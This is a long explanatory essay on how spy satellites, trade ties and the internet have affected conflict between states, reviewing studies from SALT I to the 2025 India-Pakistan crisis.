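Satellites can provide information even when a rival refuses to talk. American planners considered early on how to make the Soviet Union tolerate them. A 1950 report from RAND, an American research institute, concluded that spy satellites could not stay secret for long and that the United States would have to create favourable conditions for using them (Gallagher and Steinbruner, *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security*). The alternative was to send aircraft through Soviet airspace. In May 1960 the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and a summit in Paris collapsed.

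That August the United States recovered the first film from Corona, a satellite that dropped its photographs in capsules for aircraft to catch in mid-air. The mission photographed more Soviet territory than all the earlier U-2 flights combined. The Soviet Union soon had similar satellites and stopped pressing for a ban on them.

Analysts could now count airfields, submarines in port and the underground silos from which many long-range missiles are launched. They could also look for preparations for an attack, such as troops leaving their barracks or bridging equipment near a border. In *Cold War in Space*, Muszyński-Sulima (2023) argues that satellites gave both superpowers unprecedented amounts of information about each other and ended the early Cold War's shortage of intelligence.

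A government can easily bluff in a message, but a convincing fake missile base requires excavation, roads and regular traffic that look real every time a satellite passes. Small activities are much easier to hide than an invasion force of 100,000 troops. In 1998 India prepared for nuclear tests largely at night and timed its work to avoid American satellites, and the tests surprised the United States.

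### How satellites made SALT I possible

Satellites allowed the superpowers to verify an arms agreement without inspectors, whom the Soviet Union had long refused to admit because it considered inspection a form of spying. In May 1972 the two governments signed two agreements, known as SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. One restricted missile defences, and the other froze the number of land-based launchers for long-range missiles and limited the number on submarines.

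Both agreements had the same basic rules for verification. Each side would rely on its own "national technical means", a phrase that covered satellites without mentioning them. Each also agreed not to interfere with the other's means or obstruct verification through deliberate concealment.

The agreements limited launchers because a satellite could photograph a silo but could not show how many warheads were on the missile inside. Both sides exploited this by putting several warheads on each missile, so the number of warheads grew even though the number of launchers was frozen. Satellites eased the commitment problem for anything they could photograph, because they gave early warning of cheating. A government could still break its promise, but silos took so long to build that the other side would have had time to respond.

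### Did satellites reduce disputes?

In a study for the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke tested whether reconnaissance satellites reduced conflict. They combined new data on which countries had these satellites between 1950 and 2010 with records of militarized interstate disputes. Countries with satellites were less likely than others to be attacked in a major dispute, even when Early and Gartzke accounted for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries. Their summary of the study for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, does not give the size of the effect.

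Early and Gartzke's explanation is that satellites make surprise attacks harder. An invader has to gather troops, fuel and vehicles, and it may not attack if it knows its target can see them. The target then has less reason to strike first out of fear. In the earlier example of a prize worth 100, a first-strike advantage of 0.15 left no settlement that both sides would accept. If satellites reduced that advantage to 0.05, A would expect 55 from attacking (0.65 × 100 − 10), and B would let A have up to 65 to avoid a war. Both sides would therefore accept any split that gave A between 55 and 65.

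This could also explain why the finding concerns major disputes. A patrol boat can seize a trawler, or border guards can open fire, without a build-up that a satellite would detect.

Early and Gartzke also explain why satellites might not make their owners more aggressive. A government that learns of a rival's weakness from a spy is tempted to launch a surprise attack, because the rival will fix the weakness as soon as it discovers the leak. But rivals know that satellites are overhead and can do little about them. Both sides can therefore take the satellite owner's advantage into account when they bargain, and the weaker side is more likely to make concessions.

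The main doubt about the study is whether satellites caused the difference. For most of the period, only a few unusual countries had them. The first three, the United States, the Soviet Union and China, all had nuclear weapons, which could have deterred attackers even without satellites. Japan and Germany would be a better test, because they have reconnaissance satellites but no nuclear weapons of their own. But they launched their first reconnaissance satellites only in 2003 and 2006, near the end of the data, and both had American protection. Controlling for general military power might not remove all these differences.

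Another kind of selection might make the effect look too small. Governments with dangerous rivals have more reason to buy satellites, so one would expect satellite owners to face more attacks than other states. The finding that they faced fewer is therefore more impressive.

Even if satellites protect their owners, they may not reduce the total number of wars, because the owners might attack others more often. The 1991 Gulf War shows how satellites can help an attacking army. Before it invaded Kuwait, Iraq had been buying satellite images from France. France then stopped selling them. According to *When the Enemy Has Our Eyes*, this gave the United States a temporary monopoly on satellite images, which the American-led coalition used to plan the offensive that drove Iraq out. Early and Gartzke's argument is strongest when rivals can watch each other, but in this war only one side could see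 the battlefield well.

### When transparency makes things worse

Satellites can also expose a weakness that a government is hiding. In June 1961 American analysts thought the Soviet Union might have 50 to 100 launchers for long-range missiles. By September, Corona photographs had helped them cut the estimate to between 10 and 25. A senior Pentagon official then made clear in a speech that the United States knew it was far ahead. Some historians think this helped persuade Khrushchev to put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, within reach of American cities, and so helped cause the crisis that led to the hotline.

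Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord made a broader case against transparency in *The Surprising Logic of Transparency* (1999). They examined seven crises, from the War of 1812 to the 1969 border clashes between China and the Soviet Union. According to Wilson Quarterly's *Too Much Information*, neither side wanted war in any of them, but four led to war. Finel and Lord argue that open societies produce so much information that a rival can find evidence for whatever it already believes. The press also gives more attention to threats than to quiet offers of compromise, and publicity makes it harder for leaders to settle a dispute in private.

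Seven crises are too few to show how often openness prevents a crisis from starting. Finel and Lord also focused mainly on open politics, such as public debate and a free press, and a photograph of a missile silo is less ambiguous than a speech. But private companies have since brought satellite images into public debate. Carnegie Endowment (1999) predicted that buyers of commercial images would be able to tell tanks from trucks and follow large troop movements, and that the consequences would depend on who used the images. Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos (2021), in *Private Eyes in the Sky*, argue that people outside government can now use them to check official claims, which may affect public support for leaders and their foreign policies.

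Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine shows how little being observed can matter to a government that has decided to attack. From late 2021, commercial satellite images showed Russian troops and armour gathering near the border, and the United States publicly warned of an invasion. Russia said the troops were on exercises, and in mid-February it announced that some were going home. It invaded on 24 February. Russian leaders knew that others could see the build-up and evidently thought they could win without surprise.

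The images also could not show what President Vladimir Putin intended. French military intelligence saw the build-up but considered an invasion unlikely because Russia stood to lose so much. Israel had made a similar mistake in 1973, when its analysts judged war unlikely even though reconnaissance showed Egyptian forces massing along the Suez Canal.

Ukraine relied on allies and commercial companies for most of its satellite images, so Russia's invasion does not directly contradict the finding about countries that own satellites. The invasion fits less well with Early and Gartzke's expectation that the spread of commercial images would make major conventional wars less likely, although one war cannot refute a claim about probabilities. In a later article, Gartzke and Early argue that satellites help Ukrainian soldiers see where Russia is preparing to strike, and so make aggression less rewarding.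 That could deter future invasions, but only if leaders consider it before they attack.

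## Trade and interstate conflict since 1945

In 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed placing French and German coal and steel under a common authority, partly to prevent another war between the two countries. His plan eventually led to the European Union, and France and Germany have stayed at peace. But both were democracies, feared the Soviet Union and relied on American protection, any of which could explain the peace. Researchers have compared thousands of pairs of states to separate the effect of trade from these other influences.

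### How the statistical studies work

In most of these studies, each row of data describes one pair of states in one year, such as France and Germany in 1970. One column records whether the pair had a militarized interstate dispute that year. Another measures how much the two depend on each other, usually as their trade divided by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. Other columns cover factors that could affect both trade and conflict, such as distance, military power and type of government. A regression then estimates how the risk of a dispute differs between otherwise similar pairs that trade more or less.

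Studies of trade and conflict need to account for other variables, such as distance. Neighbouring states trade heavily because transport between them is cheap, but they also have borders to dispute and armies that can reach each other. A study that ignored distance could easily make trade appear to cause conflict.

The political scientists John Oneal and Bruce Russett did the best-known work of this kind. Their *Causes of Peace* (2001) used data on nearly 10,000 pairs of countries from 1885 to 1992, leaving out most of the two world wars. They assumed that the risk of conflict depends mainly on the state that needs the trade less, because it has less to lose by fighting. If two countries' trade equals 5 per cent of one's GDP and 0.2 per cent of the other's, their measure is the lower figure, 0.2 per cent.

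Oneal and Russett paid particular attention to disputes in which at least one soldier died, because the wider category includes incidents such as Peru's navy seizing American fishing boats. They estimated the risk for two neighbouring minor powers that are not allies and have had no fatal dispute for seven years. If the two states trade little, the chance that a fatal dispute will begin in a given year is 0.86 per cent. If their trade is near the top of the range for neighbours, the chance is 0.58 per cent. Among 1,000 such pairs, about nine a year would start a fatal dispute at the lower level of trade and about six at the higher level.

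Trade reduced the risk by 32 per cent, while a similar change in the democracy score of the less democratic state reduced it by 86 per cent and a large imbalance of power reduced it by 71 per cent. These figures do not support the claim in *Trade, Not Troops* (Marwala, 2026) that trade is the "primary engine" of peace.

### Why Barbieri found the opposite

Katherine Barbieri studied the years 1870 to 1938 in *Economic Interdependence* (Barbieri 1996). She found that low or moderate trade interdependence reduced the risk of a dispute between states, but extensive interdependence increased it. Trade had no apparent effect on wars, but the data included only 14 wars, so she could have missed an effect.

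Gartzke and Li (2003), in *Measure for Measure*, traced the disagreement to how each side measured interdependence, rather than to the difference in period. Oneal and Russett divided a pair's trade by a country's GDP, while Barbieri divided it by the country's total trade. Suppose countries X and Y each have a GDP of 1,000. X has total trade of 100, including 50 with its neighbour, and Y has total trade of 800, including 100 with its neighbour. X is far more dependent on its neighbour than Y by Barbieri's measure (50 per cent against 12.5), but less dependent by Oneal and Russett's (5 per cent against 10).

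Gartzke and Li ran regressions with both measures and reproduced both results. They also found that countries with a high share of trade with one partner tend to trade little overall. Barbieri's result may therefore partly reflect a higher risk of conflict among countries that are closed to the world economy. For the argument that war is too expensive, it is better to measure trade against GDP, because Y would lose twice as much as X if trade with its neighbour stopped.

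### Whether peace causes trade instead

Bad relations can reduce trade, as they did in the Pig War, so trade and peace could go together even if trade did not prevent conflict. Oneal and Russett found that a pair's trade over the previous seven years helped to predict fatal disputes even after they accounted for the pair's past disputes. But businesses can anticipate a dispute, so trade may fall beforehand without helping to cause it. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008) found some signs of this in *Make Trade Not War?*. In their preferred estimates, trade was below its normal level three years before a dispute, fell to more than 35 per cent below normal during it, and took about 17 years to recover.

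Nathaniel Beck, Jonathan Katz and Richard Tucker raised another problem in 1998. A pair of states that was at peace last year will probably be at peace this year, so the two years are not independent evidence. When they adjusted for the number of years since a pair's last dispute, the effect of trade disappeared. Oneal and Russett object that trade may be one reason the peace lasted, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect researchers want to measure. In *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications* (Russett and Oneal 1999), they also found no effect across all pairs when they used their critics' models, but found one among neighbours and pairs that included a major power. Focusing on states able to fight each other is reasonable, but the result depended on that choice.

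In 2004 Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny jointly estimated the effect of trade on disputes and the effect of disputes on trade, using an equation for each. They concluded that conflict reduces trade but trade does not reduce conflict, and they defended this conclusion in later work. *Trade Does Promote Peace* (Hegre, Oneal and Russett, 2010) re-analysed the data from two studies that had reached this result. One study had left distance out of its equation for disputes, and the other had not properly accounted for the size of the countries. After correcting these problems, Hegre, Oneal and Russett found that trade did reduce conflict.

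Hegre and his co-authors also argue that if violence harms commerce, rational leaders should consider that before they fight. This argument is weaker than their statistical one, because a leader may not personally suffer from the lost trade and a rival may exploit his reluctance to fight. The dispute over method is also hard to settle with this kind of model, because separating trade's effect on conflict from conflict's effect on trade requires something that changes trade without otherwise affecting conflict. The distance between states and their size affect both.

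Few researchers doubt that conflict reduces trade. *Bilateral Conflict Risk and Trade* (Aizenman, Desbordes and Saadaoui, 2026) found large trade losses from armed conflict and from hostility over trade, but none from routine diplomatic quarrels.

### Trade with everyone else

Martin and his co-authors also argued that the risk of war depends on whom a country trades with. They start from a bargaining model similar to Fearon's. If a country buys all its grain from a neighbour, a war between them would leave it short of food. If it also buys from ten other countries, it can replace the neighbour's grain and has less reason to make concessions to avoid a war. More trade between the two should therefore reduce the risk of war between them, while more trade with the rest of the world should raise it.

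Martin and colleagues tested this on disputes between 1950 and 2000 that involved at least a display of force. For pairs of countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart, the average yearly risk of such a dispute in 2000 was 4.46 per cent. They estimate that it would have been 4.81 per cent if trade between the two countries had stayed at its 1970 level, and 3.41 per cent if their trade with other countries had stayed at its 1970 level. Together, they estimate, the two kinds of trade growth raised the risk from 3.67 to 4.46 per cent. For countries more than 2,000 kilometres apart, neither kind had much effect.

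The finding that trade between two countries reduces conflict between them is the less secure of the two. The effect disappeared when the 2008 study compared each pair of countries only with itself in other years, which the study attributes to unreliable trade figures for countries in conflict. Jong-Wha Lee and Ju Hyun Pyun dispute the other finding, that trade with the rest of the world makes conflict more likely. Using 243,225 yearly observations of country pairs from the same half-century, they found that this trade also promotes peace, especially between distant countries (summary reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Free Trade and Peace*, 2019). But in a later survey, *Trade in the shadow of war* (2024), Thoenig, who co-wrote the 2008 study, still associates such trade with a higher risk of conflict.

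### The capitalist peace

Erik Gartzke argued that researchers had focused on the wrong economic ties. In *Investing in the Peace*, Gartzke, Li and Boehmer (2001) point out that international capital markets are far larger than trade in goods, and that investors react quickly to political danger. They also reject the idea that economic ties prevent conflict simply by giving states more to lose, since a rival can respond by demanding more.

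Gartzke and his co-authors argue that economic ties let governments send costly signals without moving troops. When a leader makes a threat, investors may withdraw their money and borrowing may become more expensive, so persisting shows resolve. When they repeated Oneal and Russett's analysis with measures of financial and monetary ties added, the new measures usually had a significant effect, while the effects of trade and shared democracy were small or statistically insignificant.

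Gartzke's 2007 article *The Capitalist Peace* added economic development to the explanation. Rich countries depend more on skills and investment than on land, so they have less to gain by conquering a neighbour, much as Angell had argued before 1914. But wealth also pays for navies and aircraft that make it easier to fight far from home. Gartzke found that development reduced conflict between neighbours but not between distant states. He concluded that development, open capital markets and similar foreign-policy interests explained the peace that others had attributed to democracy.

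These causes are difficult to separate because most countries with open capital markets during the Cold War were also rich, democratic and allied with the United States, and any of these could have kept them at peace. The causes may also depend on one another. *How the Wealth of Nations Conditions the Liberal Peace* (Mousseau, Hegre and Oneal, 2003) considers whether democracy and trade reduce conflict mainly among wealthier states.

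### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies use more data, and one has a better way to identify cause and effect. *Trade and War, Revisited* (Ito 2025) covers 1976 to 2014. Its main estimates control for anything constant about a pair of countries and anything that affected all of one country's relations in a given year, such as a change of government. When two democracies traded more, they were less likely to have a dispute. Ito found no such relationship for pairs of authoritarian states, perhaps because their leaders have less to fear from angry exporters and voters.

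The effect was small. Ito's main estimate implies that when two democracies double their trade, they have about 3.4 fewer disputes for every 10,000 years that such pairs are observed. The average across all pairs in the data was about 44 per 10,000 years, so the reduction is roughly 8 per cent of the average risk.

Ito could not show that trade caused the difference. Martin and his co-authors had tried to test causation using tariff preferences for poor countries, which affect how much these countries trade but should not directly affect their quarrels with neighbours. Ito found implausible values in the data for these preferences, and after correcting them got insignificant or contradictory results. Ito also measured trade four years before the dispute, as Martin and his co-authors had, but could not reproduce their main result.

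Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade*, provide stronger evidence of cause and effect. From the 1960s, better aircraft and freight planes made it cheaper to send goods by air. This helped some countries more than others because of geography. A ship from Lithuania to Iraq travels 14,000 kilometres, while the direct air route is less than 3,000. Germany and Norway already had a short sea route, so air freight changed little for them. Feng and her co-authors used such differences to study how trade affected conflict between 1962 and 2014.

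Doubling trade reduced the probability of a militarized conflict by about 30 per cent, according to *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, an article that one of the researchers co-wrote for the American think tank CSIS. Trade also made governments less likely to regard each other as rivals. The researchers found similar results in a second natural experiment, the opening of Soviet airspace in 1985, which shortened flights between Western Europe and East Asia.

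However, air routes also carry tourists, students and diplomats, so some of the study's estimated effect of trade may come from personal contact. They carry soldiers too, which could bias the estimate in the other direction. The estimate may also apply less to neighbours that trade mostly by road or rail, and these pairs have the most disputes. CSIS suggests that trade helped to stabilise East Asia, but the region also became more peaceful because China changed its foreign policy and the wars in Indochina ended.

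### McDonald's, Dell and the popular version

The journalist Thomas Friedman turned the argument about trade into two rules. In the 1990s he observed that no two countries with a McDonald's had fought each other since each got its first restaurant. He argued that a country with a middle class large enough to support the chain would prefer not to fight. In *The World Is Flat* (2005), he proposed a stricter "Dell theory", named after the computer maker, which held that two countries in the same major global supply chain would never go to war with each other while they remained part of it.

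The McDonald's rule soon failed. In 1999, NATO countries bombed Yugoslavia, and India and Pakistan fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir. Russia later fought Georgia and invaded Ukraine. All of these conflicts were between countries that had McDonald's restaurants. The pattern was weak evidence even before these wars, because many of the early McDonald's countries were rich allies of the United States and because war is rare. Ito's data show only about one case of war for every 3,000 yearly observations of a pair of countries.

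The Dell theory has a better economic basis, because a factory that loses a specialised part may have to stop production, while a shop can often replace one brand of shoes with another. Ito tested the theory using a measure of how much two countries' exports depend on parts and materials from each other. Pairs of democracies with deeper links had fewer disputes, but pairs of authoritarian states showed little or none of this benefit.

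Russia and Ukraine show why "never" is too strong. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 even though Ukrainian factories made engines for its military helicopters and ships, and Ukraine then stopped the sales. Russia was willing to lose engines that were hard to replace, although this trade was not a global supply chain of the kind Friedman described.

### Europe's gas trade with Russia

West Germany began buying Soviet gas in the 1970s, and many German leaders came to believe that trade would make Moscow more cooperative. Deliveries continued through the later crises of the Cold War. Even after Russia annexed Crimea, European companies agreed to help finance a second Nord Stream pipeline under the Baltic Sea. By 2021 Russia supplied about 45 per cent of the European Union's gas imports, and oil and gas paid for a similar share of the Russian government's budget. This trade did not stop Russia from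 launching its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine showed that selling gas to Europe did not make Russia peaceful towards all its neighbours. It is weaker evidence against the claim that trade reduces conflict between trading partners, because Russia was selling the gas to Germany when it invaded Ukraine. The Baltic pipelines also let Russia supply Germany without sending gas through Ukraine, so Russia had less to lose if a war closed the Ukrainian route. Some Russian gas still crossed Ukraine during the war, until the contract expired at the end of 2024.

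Europe's dependence on Russian gas also weakened its threat to punish an attack. Stopping purchases would hurt Russia, but it would also leave European homes and factories short of fuel, so Russian leaders had reason to doubt that Europe would do it. In the summer of 2022, Russia cut most of the gas supply to pressure Ukraine's supporters, and Europe then found other suppliers at great expense.

Trade between Russia and Ukraine may have mattered more. *Can sanctions deter wars?* (Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig, 2026) simulates how this trade affected the risk of war. In its model, the probability of war is 1 − (*C*/*η*)², where *C* is what war would cost the two countries together and *η* measures how uncertain each is about the other. The probability is zero if *C* equals *η*, and rises to about 6 per cent (1 − 0.97²) if *C* then falls by 3 per cent.

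After 2014, Ukraine halved its imports from Russia. According to the simulation, this reduced the share of consumption Ukraine would lose in a war by nearly 2 percentage points, but raised the probability of war by more than 5 percentage points. The model also suggests that a credible threat in 2021 to impose the sanctions of 2024 could have prevented the invasion.

The model assumes that a higher cost makes war less likely, so these figures show what would follow if the theory were correct but do not test it. The model also sets the risk of war at zero in 1995, shortly after Russia had promised to respect Ukraine's borders. Ukraine reduced its imports because Russia had already attacked it, so keeping the trade would have meant relying on an enemy.

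### Weaponized interdependence

Most studies of pairs of states miss a danger that the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman called "weaponized interdependence." In a 2019 article, they argued that the world economy runs through networks in which a few central points handle much of the traffic. A state with authority over such a point can watch what others do and cut them off, as Britain did with undersea cables.

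Their main financial example is SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries messages between banks about international payments. SWIFT kept some of its data in the United States, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 the US Treasury demanded records from the company and used them to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, under pressure from Washington, the European Union made SWIFT disconnect many Iranian banks. The banks then had great difficulty handling foreign payments, including those for oil.

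Many of the banks regained access to SWIFT in 2016, after Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme. In 2018, the United States left the nuclear agreement and restored its own sanctions, and SWIFT again suspended some Iranian banks. This is a commitment problem, because a state that can cut others off cannot easily make a credible promise never to do so again.

Such pressure can be an alternative to war because it lets a government show resolve without using force. But it can make war more likely if the target expects its position to get worse. In the summer of 1941 the United States froze Japan's assets and cut off its oil, and Japan attacked that December, partly to seize oil fields in South-East Asia before its own reserves ran out. Repeatedly using a central network to apply this pressure also gives other states a reason to leave it. Russia and China have built their own systems for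 payment messages. If more trade moves to such systems, rivals will be harder to coerce but will also lose less by fighting.

### Ordinary pairs and great-power rivals

Most of the evidence suggests that trade between two countries modestly reduces the risk of disputes between them. For neighbours with the 4.46 per cent yearly risk of a dispute that Martin and his co-authors calculated for 2000, the chance of at least one dispute in twenty years would be about 60 per cent if each year were independent. Doubling their trade would lower that chance to 47 per cent if Feng's estimate is right, and to about 57 per cent with the smaller reduction in Ito's data. Most of these disputes would never have become wars, and none of the studies includes enough wars to measure trade's effect on war precisely.

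These averages may not apply to great powers. Oneal and Russett's main model gives pairs that include a major power a higher baseline risk of conflict, but it assumes that trade has the same effect on all pairs. Martin and his co-authors likewise adjust for the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council without estimating a separate effect of trade for them. Such an estimate would be unreliable because these five countries form only ten pairs.

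Trade probably does less to reduce conflict between rivals. Each may worry that the other will spend its gains from trade on weapons. If both have nuclear weapons, an all-out war would be so destructive that lost trade would add little to the damage, though trade could still discourage a blockade or a clash at sea. The United States and the Soviet Union traded very little and never fought a war with each other, so heavy trade was not necessary for peace between them. The type of government may matter too. In Ito's main estimate, the effect of trade between a democracy and an authoritarian state is about a quarter of the effect between two democracies.

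The United States and China are the most important current case. Mayer, Mejean and Thoenig (2025), in *The Fragmentation Paradox*, estimate that thirty years of growing reliance on Chinese products have made disputes with China more costly for the United States. Reducing that reliance, which is one aim of current American policy, could strengthen the American position in negotiations. But it would also weaken the incentives for restraint and could make a dispute more likely to escalate. Aizenman and colleagues estimate that worsening relations between countries over the past decade have already put about $334 billion of international trade at risk, about half of it between the United States and China.

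## The internet and conflict between states since the 1990s

The internet made it cheap for ordinary people in different countries to talk to each other. Telegrams cost too much for casual conversation, and radio listeners could not reply. In the 1990s, many enthusiasts expected this new contact to weaken nationalism and make war less likely.

### Negroponte and the Nobel campaign

Nicholas Negroponte, a co-founder of the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made the best-known predictions. In his 1995 book *Being Digital*, quoted in an Elon University collection of early forecasts, he conceded that computers could not stop hunger or settle moral questions. But he thought the digital age would triumph because it was "decentralizing, globalizing, harmonizing, and empowering", and he expected great changes to the nation-state. In the summary of his lecture *Being Global*,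 he wrote that worldwide access would lead to "global understanding and peace". According to The New Atlantis, an American magazine, he predicted in the late 1990s that the internet would end nationalism. He evidently did not think this had happened by 2013, when he called nationalism "the biggest disease on the planet" in a talk for the Long Now Foundation.

In 2010 Riccardo Luna, the editor of the Italian edition of *Wired*, proposed the internet for the Nobel Peace Prize. SitePoint's *Could The Internet Win the 2010 Nobel Peace Prize?* reprints the campaign's manifesto, which called contact with others "the most effective antidote against hatred and conflict". Negroponte was one of the campaign's ambassadors. According to PEN America's *Chinese, Russian Activists Nominated for Nobel*, its supporters also included Shirin Ebadi, the Iranian lawyer who won the 2003 prize. A columnist for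 KMWorld (2010) who liked the idea admitted that the case was "weak based on results". His examples included dissidents in Iran and China, who were challenging their own governments rather than preventing a war. The Nobel committee gave the prize to Liu Xiaobo, an imprisoned Chinese writer.

Supporters expected contact with foreigners to make people less hostile to them, and citizens who could speak out to restrain leaders who wanted war. They also thought governments would find it harder to lie when anyone could check the facts. The New Atlantis objects that such predictions assume groups never have fundamentally different interests. Rivals with opposed interests can still avoid war if they can judge each other's strength and determination, but conversations between private citizens reveal little about either.

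### Phones and violence within states

Most research on digital communication and violence concerns conflict within states. In 2015 the *Journal of Peace Research* devoted a special issue to the subject, and Dafoe and Lyall reviewed the results in *From cell phones to conflict?*. Several studies, mainly of Africa, found more violence in places with mobile phone coverage, perhaps because phones help rebels organise. A study of Iraq found fewer attacks on government and coalition forces where coverage was better, possibly because phones helped Iraqis inform on insurgents.

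Dafoe and Lyall suspect that the studies disagree partly because they counted attacks differently. The studies that found more violence relied on news reports, while the Iraq study used military records. Journalists hear about more attacks where people have phones. When the political scientist Nils Weidmann compared both kinds of record for Afghanistan, phone coverage was associated with more violence in the news reports but not in the military records. Counts of disputes between states could have the same bias.

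Weidmann's own article in the special issue, *Communication networks and the transnational spread of ethnic conflict*, comes closer to testing the claim about contact. He used records of international phone calls from 1996 to 2007 to find the ten countries that people in each state called most. Ethnic conflict in those countries raised the risk of ethnic violence at home by at least as much as conflict in countries less than 950 kilometres away. He could not tell who was calling or what they said. Callers may have felt solidarity with people like themselves abroad and copied their methods. If so, contact created sympathy across a border, as Negroponte hoped, but also more violence. Weidmann did not study whether countries connected by many calls became more or less likely to fight each other.

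In a newer study, *Information and Communication Technologies and the Dynamics of Civil Conflict*, Arslan (2023) examined whether faster networks helped insurgents in Afghanistan. The study used detailed American military records of attacks to compare 165 new 3G towers, which gave phones usable internet access, with 339 new towers for the older 2G network. In an area 8 kilometres wide, a new 3G tower was associated with about seven more insurgent attacks over 75 days than a new 2G tower. Arslan acknowledges that it is difficult to show that the towers caused the attacks, because companies built in cities and along main roads first.

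Arslan's explanation in *Did 3G Make Afghan Insurgents Fight More Effectively?* (2025) also suggests why the result may not apply to wars between states. Insurgents have to hide, so they gain a lot from being able to train, supervise and coordinate fighters without meeting. A regular army can gather its soldiers on a base and already has its own secure communications equipment, so it would gain little from a commercial phone network in a war with another state.

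### Internet access and disputes between states

Very few studies have tested whether the internet affects disputes between states. *Antecedents of the Digital Peace* (Pasley, 2000), an early attempt to find a peaceful effect of advanced technology, used 1,042 pairs of opponents in militarized disputes between 1950 and 1992. Pasley scored how far each dispute escalated on a scale from 1 to 22, where 22 meant war. With other factors held constant, disputes between two high-technology states scored about 1.3 points lower than those between two low-technology states. This difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and the data contain only 50 such disputes. When only one side had advanced technology, disputes scored about one point higher. Technology had no clear effect on the number of deaths.

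Pasley's data end before most people had heard of the internet. He counted states as technologically advanced if they were strong in fields such as aerospace, nuclear energy and computers, so his result may partly reflect nuclear deterrence. He also studied only disputes that had already begun, so he could not tell whether technology prevented others from starting.

Kostyuk and Gartzke (2024), in *Fighting in Cyberspace*, studied internet access by combining the record of militarized disputes with a database of cyber incidents between rival states. They found that countries took part in more cyber conflict and less conventional conflict as their internet access grew.

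This is the most favourable statistical evidence for Negroponte's side, but Kostyuk and Gartzke do not think that contact between citizens explains it. In *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia’s Invasion* (2022), they repeat Gartzke's earlier argument that economic development makes conquest less profitable, and add that states now have more to gain by stealing or controlling information. In their view, the economic changes that spread the internet also reduced conventional conflict.

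Internet access rises with income, so some of its apparent effect could be due to wealth. The analysis that Kostyuk and Gartzke describe in their 2022 article also covers only 2000 to 2010, when few people in poorer countries used social media.

### Online nationalism and leaders' posts

Nationalism has flourished on Chinese social media. In 2024 a man with a knife attacked a Japanese mother and child in the city of Suzhou and fatally wounded a Chinese woman who tried to stop him. Some users called the Chinese woman a traitor. *Gripped by Fear* (Stevens, 2025) reports that even the *Global Times*, a nationalist Communist Party newspaper, condemned these comments, and that platforms had to issue statements against "extreme nationalism".

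Posts about past national humiliation make Chinese readers more likely to favour military force, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *How Emotional Contagion Could Lead to Conflict with China*. Such public support for force could put pressure on China's leaders during a crisis, but scholars disagree about how much it influences them. The leaders can censor the angriest posts, or let them spread and tell a foreign government that the public will not accept a compromise.

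Chinese leaders can also back down and still satisfy nationalists if they choose their words carefully. Weiss and Dafoe (2019), in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, found that Chinese citizens disapproved when their government threatened force and did nothing. But they approved of vague tough talk even when no action followed, and they were more willing to accept restraint if the government presented it as a step towards later success.

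Nationalist posts might help rivals judge China's resolve, but only if the rivals believe that angry citizens could punish a leader for retreating. In research for Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific*, Vietnamese observers tended to dismiss Chinese online nationalism as a bluff but took street protests more seriously. This fits the theory of costly signals, because a crowd could turn against the government that allowed it to gather, while censors can delete posts within hours.

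Leaders now post their own threats on social media. Harris and Lin-Greenberg (2024), in *Cheap Tweets?*, tested whether people take such threats less seriously than formal statements. They showed 977 Americans an imaginary confrontation with Iran, in which President Joe Biden made threats either on Twitter or in a White House press release. According to MIT News, respondents rated the credibility of the press releases at 3.30 out of 5 and the tweets at 3.22. Foreign-policy experts in the United States, India and Singapore took the same survey, and the medium generally made no significant difference. A foreign government in a real crisis would have much more information than these respondents, but the result gives no reason to think social media has made threats more credible.

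Social media users have sometimes called for peace. In February 2019 India bombed a site in Pakistan after a militant attack in Kashmir, and Pakistan captured an Indian pilot, Abhinandan Varthaman, in the fighting that followed. The National Interest's *Dangerous Political Agendas in India and Pakistan are Being Promoted Via Twitter* (2020) describes users on both sides sharing the hashtag #SayNoToWar and calling for the pilot's release. Pakistan's prime minister, Imran Khan, soon let him go, and tension eased. This is a good example of what the Nobel campaigners had in mind, but other governments were also urging restraint, and Khan had his own reasons to end a crisis with a stronger neighbour.

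### India and Pakistan in May 2025

The next major crisis between India and Pakistan began on 22 April 2025, when militants killed 26 people, most of them tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement and asked for an impartial investigation. India launched strikes on 7 May, and the two countries exchanged fire until a ceasefire on 10 May. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* calls the conflict their most serious military crisis in decades.

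False and hostile posts spread widely on both sides during the fighting between India and Pakistan, although the two countries should be a favourable case for the claim that contact reduces hostility. Many people in both countries read English, and spoken Hindi and Urdu are so similar that users hardly need machine translation to understand each other's videos. *Breaking News* (2025) lists false reports in India that the port of Karachi was in ruins and that Pakistan's army chief was under arrest. Pakistan's official government account on X, formerly Twitter, used a clip from a video game to illustrate the country's military operations. Global Voices' *Guns, gags and trolls* (2025) also describes AI-generated images and misogynistic memes.

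Much of the material reached people through established media. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate (2025) found coordinated campaigns on both sides and reported that major Indian television channels broadcast unverified claims. Some pro-government Indian influencers openly described their own falsehoods as "electronic warfare". The Guardian article *How social media lies fuelled a rush to war* reported that journalists and ministers in Pakistan repeated claims based on old or AI-generated footage, but found the problem worse in India.

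Officials tried to control information as well as correct it. India's government ran a fact-checking service but also ordered X to block more than 8,000 accounts, including those of some foreign news organisations. Pakistan, by contrast, lifted its ban on X shortly before the fighting, which gave its citizens access to more news and rumours. Independent analysts used satellite images to check some military claims. South Asian Voices, a publication on the region's security, reports that nationalists attacked balanced coverage online and that corrections could not keep up with new claims. Lies were eventually exposed, but the fighting lasted only four days, which was too short for this to help much.

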